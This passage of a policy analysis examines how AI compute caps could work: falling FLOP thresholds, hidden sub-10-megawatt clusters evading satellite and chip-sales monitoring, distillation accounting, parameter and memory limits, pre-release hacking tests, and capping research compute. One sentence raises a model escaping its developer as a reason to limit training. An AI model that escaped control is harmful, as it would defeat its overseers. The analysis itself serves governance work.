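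According to IT之家, McCandlish says that recent gains have come largely from better algorithms, and he wants regulators to consider not just compute but also what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. In its framework, Anthropic likewise expects the FLOP needed for a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capability. McCandlish also thinks the lower threshold will affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic could presumably bear the costs more easily than a smaller company.

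### Training in secret

Efficient training also makes a cap easier to break unnoticed, a worry backslashN raised the day after McCandlish's disclosure. Under Plan A, a proposed international agreement, developers would publish their improved methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, smaller, unmonitored clusters might be big enough. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

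The size of the problem depends on how small a cluster can finish training in a reasonable time. The table assumes H100 chips running at 40% utilisation and drawing about one kilowatt each.

| Cluster | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 2,048 chips | 2 MW | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
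| 10,000 chips | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months, and a copy of its cluster would use about a fifth of that power. A hidden cluster just below 10 megawatts could exceed a 10^25 FLOP cap in a month. The same cluster would need most of a year to reach the 10^26 FLOP that Nesov thinks a model like Fable 5 now takes, so his reply only partly resolves the worry about hidden clusters.

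Sales records would help find the chips, but they leave large gaps. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so ten thousand chips is 0.05% of the total. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed the rest to China (1.1 million) and a mixture of small companies and unknown owners (3.4 million).

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control new chips fairly well, because very few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three companies make the fast memory. Watching chips in known data centres is also practical. Hidden chips that already exist are the weak point, and the problem gets worse as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They say neither Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal nor Aguirre's includes a way to find hidden chips, although Al Ramiah and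 colleagues set the cap at 10^25.

MIRI's draft tries to close this gap by banning any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose such a small number because someone with 16 chips would need five years to reach even their lower cap, as the first row of the table shows. The ban would be hard to enforce, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 and fit in an ordinary room, but a developer would have to combine many such clusters to train anything like V4-Pro.

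Published weights also make secret work easier. A hidden project could download V4-Pro and improve it with only a fraction of the compute that DeepSeek spent. To address this, Scher and colleagues would limit further training of any model that existed before the treaty to 10^23 FLOP. For V4-Pro, that allows training on about 340 billion more tokens of text. It might also allow substantial reinforcement learning. The training that turned the pretrained V3 into R1-Zero, and raised its score on competition mathematics by 62 points, took an estimated 2 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The limit would have allowed this training with the inspectors' approval.

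### Lowering the cap over time

Lowering the cap as training methods improve would keep the abilities of permitted models roughly constant. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower after that.

Suppose a cap starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls threefold a year. V4-Pro's training compute, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the simplest estimate, would exceed the cap within two weeks, and V3's 3.3 × 10^24 would exceed it after about a year. A cap on training wouldn't outlaw models that already existed, but after two years DeepSeek could train a new model as capable as V4-Pro only if it used about a ninth of the compute.

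Lowering the cap each year would end the yearly improvement that makes a fixed cap seem like a minor restriction, and it would make enforcement steadily harder. If the cap fell sixfold a year, to match Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress, it would be 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could perform that much computation in 17 months, so inspectors would soon have to monitor even smaller groups of chips.

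Progress doesn't always justify lowering the cap. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator would have reason to raise the cap if it learned that models of a certain size are safe, or that society has become better at withstanding attacks.

### Counting the teacher's compute

*Keep the Future Human* has a rule that counts the compute used to train a larger model toward the training compute of any model distilled from its text. Under that rule, nobody could train a large model abroad or in an earlier year and then distill it into one that counts as small.

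V4-Pro's official teachers were more than ten specialist versions of itself. If the rule covered them and counted their shared pretraining once, it would add only their separate post-training to V4-Pro's total. If that post-training took 10^23 FLOP per specialist, ten specialists would bring the total to about 1.1 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the pretraining again for every specialist would push the total above 10^26 FLOP, which would be absurd because DeepSeek did the pretraining only once.

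Claude's alleged contribution would make a much bigger difference under Aguirre's rule. Anthropic reported about 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek before V4-Pro came out. If DeepSeek used them to train V4-Pro, the rule would add Claude's entire training compute, perhaps 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's approach would add only the compute used to generate private training text. Assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange and Nesov's guess of 450 billion active parameters for Claude, that comes to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 0.01% of V4-Pro's own training compute.

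Neither number measures how much V4-Pro learned from Claude. The Commission's is almost certainly too small, because it ignores the compute used to train Claude, and Aguirre's is too large for a model trained on only a few of Claude's answers. Aguirre's rule would also need an exception for text on the open web, since nearly every recent model was trained on some answers by GPT-4 or its successors. To apply the rule, a regulator would need to see the training data. MIRI's draft would give inspectors supervised access to all the data and code for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and a serious rule on teacher models probably requires that much access.

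### Limits on chips and parameters

A limit on total parameters would stop developers from getting around a FLOP cap by adding more and more inactive experts. A one-trillion limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

But such a limit might achieve little. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash overtook V4-Pro on Artificial Analysis's index with only 552 billion parameters, and a limit low enough to exclude it would also exclude V3. Moonshot's experiments suggest that halving the number of experts raises the compute needed by only about 20%, so developers could make up much of the loss with better data or a little more training.

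Limits on chips would affect V4-Pro more, because they can apply to running a model as well as training it. MIRI's limit covers memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 1,600 gigabytes, so running it on a single cluster would require a monitored facility. At half a byte per parameter it would fit, with some loss of precision, so the draft would make V4-Pro somewhat harder to use in private but not impossible.

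Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would barely constrain V4-Pro, which needs about 10^11 FLOP per token and so could still produce about a billion tokens per second. A limit that high is aimed at enormous systems, perhaps millions of AI agents working together, and would not stop someone from having V4-Pro reason about one problem for a very long time.

### Testing ability instead

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute it took to train. They limit FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under their draft, inspectors could also examine the model during any approved run and pause the run if its abilities looked worrying.

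Pretraining loss is a possible compromise because developers can forecast it and it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan discusses using it as a limit but warns that it does not account for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, for example, started with the same pretraining loss as V3's base model and made all its gains in mathematics after pretraining, so a limit on loss would have treated the two models as equivalent. It would also ignore the specialists and distillation used to make V4-Pro.

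Testing a finished model's hacking ability would be more direct. If the law banned the release of any model that solves more than 40% of CAISI's hacking exercises, V4-Pro, at 32%, would be legal, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 would not. A 30% limit would also ban V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which also scored 32%. Unlike a FLOP cap, this rule would treat models with the same hacking ability the same way, regardless of their training compute.

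The result would still be open to dispute, since CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score from a subset of the exercises and limited how much the model could write. A user with more patience or better tools might get better results from it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting limits with a margin of safety for such uncertainty. If the real danger began at 40%, a ten-point margin would put the limit at 30%, which would keep V4-Pro off the market.

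Such a test has to come before release, because DeepSeek could not have recalled V4-Pro's weights after publishing them, even if the model had then failed. But a model that is dangerous even inside the company, because it might escape or be stolen, is already dangerous when the test begins. This is the strongest reason to keep some limit on training even where regulators trust their tests.

### Limiting research compute

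Newer proposals would limit the compute a company uses to improve AI, rather than capping individual training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, with independent auditors checking the figures. Companies would then shift most of their research compute to serving customers and to safety work. In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute to make its models more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

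Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, supports this kind of rule. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stayed the same, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of a company's total would reduce the rate of progress by about half. The exponents are uncertain, and companies would keep buying chips, so the actual slowdown could be smaller. But the rule would limit the experiments that make each FLOP more effective, which a cap on single runs barely restricts.

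Such a rule would allow V4-Pro to be trained with 10^25 FLOP or any other amount, as long as its training and DeepSeek's other capability research together used no more than 15% of the company's compute. That limit could be tight for DeepSeek, which has far fewer chips than the American laboratories, and loose for a company with millions of chips.
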